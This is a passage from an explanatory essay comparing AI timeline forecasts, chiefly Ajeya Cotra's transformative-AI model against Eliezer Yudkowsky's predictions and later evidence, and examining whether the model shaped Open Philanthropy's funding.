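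Alexander still credits Yudkowsky for the structure of his argument. Yudkowsky thought that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something else before the 2050s, and the first seems to be happening. He had written that AGI in 2025 might come by a route some researchers already knew. He deserves credit for expecting an earlier date, but little for explaining why, because his argument allowed for deep learning either to succeed or to fail.

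Yudkowsky's timelines are hard to score because he has mostly avoided giving dates. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. In December 2022 he wrote that a child conceived then might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten, which one LessWrong commenter read as a median of late 2028. The same commenter guessed that Cotra's 2020 date for AI able to kill everyone and run the economy would have been about 2056. Cotra will have been closer if such an AI first appears after 2042, the midpoint between those dates.

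The two camps gave forecasts that can be compared on one question, whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16%, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, put it at 8%. One participant in the 2025 dispute used Christiano's view as a stand-in for Open Philanthropy's. AI reached gold level in 2025, so Yudkowsky's forecast was better, although both had thought it unlikely.

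People who considered Cotra's date too early have done worse than either of them. In 2022, the median superforecaster in the tournament expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in the year of the forecast, had already cost more than that. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked more recent forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters underestimated progress the most, that experts' forecasts and his own were also too slow, and that only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. What those leaders had promised within six months generally took six to 18 months.

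Hobbhahn has the best forecasting record among the critics who kept Cotra's framework, though he had two more years of data than she did. His best-guess version of the model had a median of 2036.

### Cotra's revisions

By 2022 Cotra gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Her timelines had shortened mainly because she now set a lower bar, which was automating AI research. Other updates partly offset this. A few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, for example, she was surprised that companies hadn't done more to commercialise language models, as she had expected products such as assistants that write emails and do simple shopping.

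Readers noticed that Cotra's probabilities rose by 3.75 percentage points a year in the late 2030s but by only one point a year in the 2040s. They implied that if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2040, it had only a 20% chance of arriving in the next decade. Cotra defended the general shape because she thought the spending boom couldn't last and each year's chance should fall once it ended. One reader agreed that growth would slow eventually, but replied that her numbers made sense only if she was fairly sure the slowdown would come around 2040, since uncertainty about the timing would make the drop more gradual. Cotra conceded that her 10% for 2026 looked a bit high.

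In a later exchange with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, she gave a 25% chance of reaching a milestone less demanding than transformative AI by about 2028, with a median of 2031 or 2032. Even so, her probabilities were roughly five times those of the 2020 model, which had given about 5% by 2028 and 10% by 2032.

Her short-term record is good. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, she came third among more than 400 people in a survey of forecasts for 2025. In a review on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she concluded that she had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. She had expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $17 billion by December 2025, but it reached $30.5 billion.

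In the same post, from January 2026, she forecast that the best METR time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By March, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. She had based the January forecast on a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, taken from the trend since 2019. Extending the 2025 trend, a doubling every three and a half months, would have given 54 hours. She had made a similar mistake in 2020, when she chose a rate of algorithmic progress that proved too slow.

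She also underestimated general progress in 2026. Her median forecast for the top score on Epoch AI's index was 169, up from 154, but Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November.

In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, she said she expected AI to automate AI research in the early 2030s. In March she gave a 10% chance that this would happen by the end of 2026 and thought it much more likely within three to five years. She counts AI research as automated if the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its rate of progress. By November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, she was warning that, on a simple extrapolation, superintelligence could arrive within a year.

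### Ability and growth in late 2026

Comparing these dates is difficult because forecasters define the target differently.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can replace every human AI researcher | 2027 |
| Cotra, February 2026 | AI better than the best experts at any remote computer task | early 2030s |
| Toby Ord, 2026 | AI able to take over the world and at least double the pace of science | 2038 |
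| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | 2040 |
| Cotra, 2020 | Affordable training of transformative AI | about 2050 |

Ord, a philosopher, told Wiblin that he couldn't rule out such an AI within nine months but thought it less likely. Cotra (2026) explains in *Six milestones for AI automation* that definitions now matter so much because, when powerful AI seems only a few years away, changing the definition can double or triple the median wait. In a 30-year forecast, a three-year difference between two milestones hardly mattered.

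Judged by AI's current abilities, the forecast of 2050 looks far too late. AI is already speeding up its own development, and Lifland and colleagues calculate that the speed-up METR found is five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. The leading models still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for ordinary office work, but they are improving quickly.

The economic evidence is much less dramatic. World growth has not come near the tenfold acceleration in Cotra's definition of transformative AI. The three companies' revenue at the end of 2025 was about 0.1% of American GDP. Even her median forecast for December 2026, $110 billion a year, would be about 0.3%.

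Slow growth alone doesn't prove that transformative AI is absent, because Cotra's definition assumes that people use the software wherever it would be profitable. Companies could have such an AI and take years to adopt it. But current models fail at too much ordinary work for slow adoption to be the whole explanation. Someone can consistently expect AI to master research in 2027 and the economy to change years later, especially if regulation or a shortage of robots or factories delays the change. The date Cotra forecast in 2020 has therefore held up better as a forecast of economic change than of ability, though few current AI forecasters would defend it as either.

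### Did the report mislead Open Philanthropy?

In December 2025 Yudkowsky asked on LessWrong whether Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had acted on bad forecasts. He believed that before ChatGPT it had based its funding on two views: that AGI was probably 30 or more years away, and that the chance of AI destroying humanity was below 10%. His main example of the first view was Cotra's report. He recalled staff telling him that such reports represented the organisation's view and would affect whether it funded MIRI, the research institute he co-founded.

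He said that evidence of internal disagreement wouldn't change his mind. He wanted to know whether people who forecast earlier dates had controlled substantial grants, or whether Open Philanthropy had promoted their views in public.

One person familiar with the thinking of Open Philanthropy's staff replied that many of them had median timelines under 30 years and put the risk above 10%. Many also thought they could do more good if AI came soon, so they concentrated on those cases. The respondent's impression was that most AI safety money had gone to work aimed at earlier dates and higher risks than Yudkowsky described, though they were unsure how to measure this. Another contributor had helped build Davidson's model, which gave earlier dates than Cotra's, and said Open Philanthropy had not waited for public opinion to change before working on it. The model's basic argument was in a spreadsheet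 by December 2021, and the report was nearly finished before ChatGPT came out.

Yudkowsky pointed to a contest in which Open Philanthropy invited people to change its views on AI. By his account, all the prize money went to critics who argued for later dates or lower risk. A participant also recalled a private talk in 2018 by two people close to the organisation, who took early dates seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that others would hear that AI was important and overlook the danger.

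These accounts suggest that Yudkowsky's claim about the money was too broad. His claim about public promotion is stronger, since the private talk is evidence that people close to Open Philanthropy kept quiet about earlier dates while the organisation's best-known forecast had a median of 2050. Nobody in the exchange gave a breakdown of grants that could show how much the report mattered.

Open Philanthropy's defenders can also point out that Cotra gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, roughly the level she had told Filan would justify urgent work. Yudkowsky doesn't accept this as an excuse. He compares it to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it will go down within a week, just as others start towards the lifeboats. With the growth rates that Alexander reports, and enough room for algorithms to improve, Cotra's model would have given more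 than 50% by 2036. A funder who believed that estimate would have had good reason to spend faster and put less into projects that needed decades to produce results.
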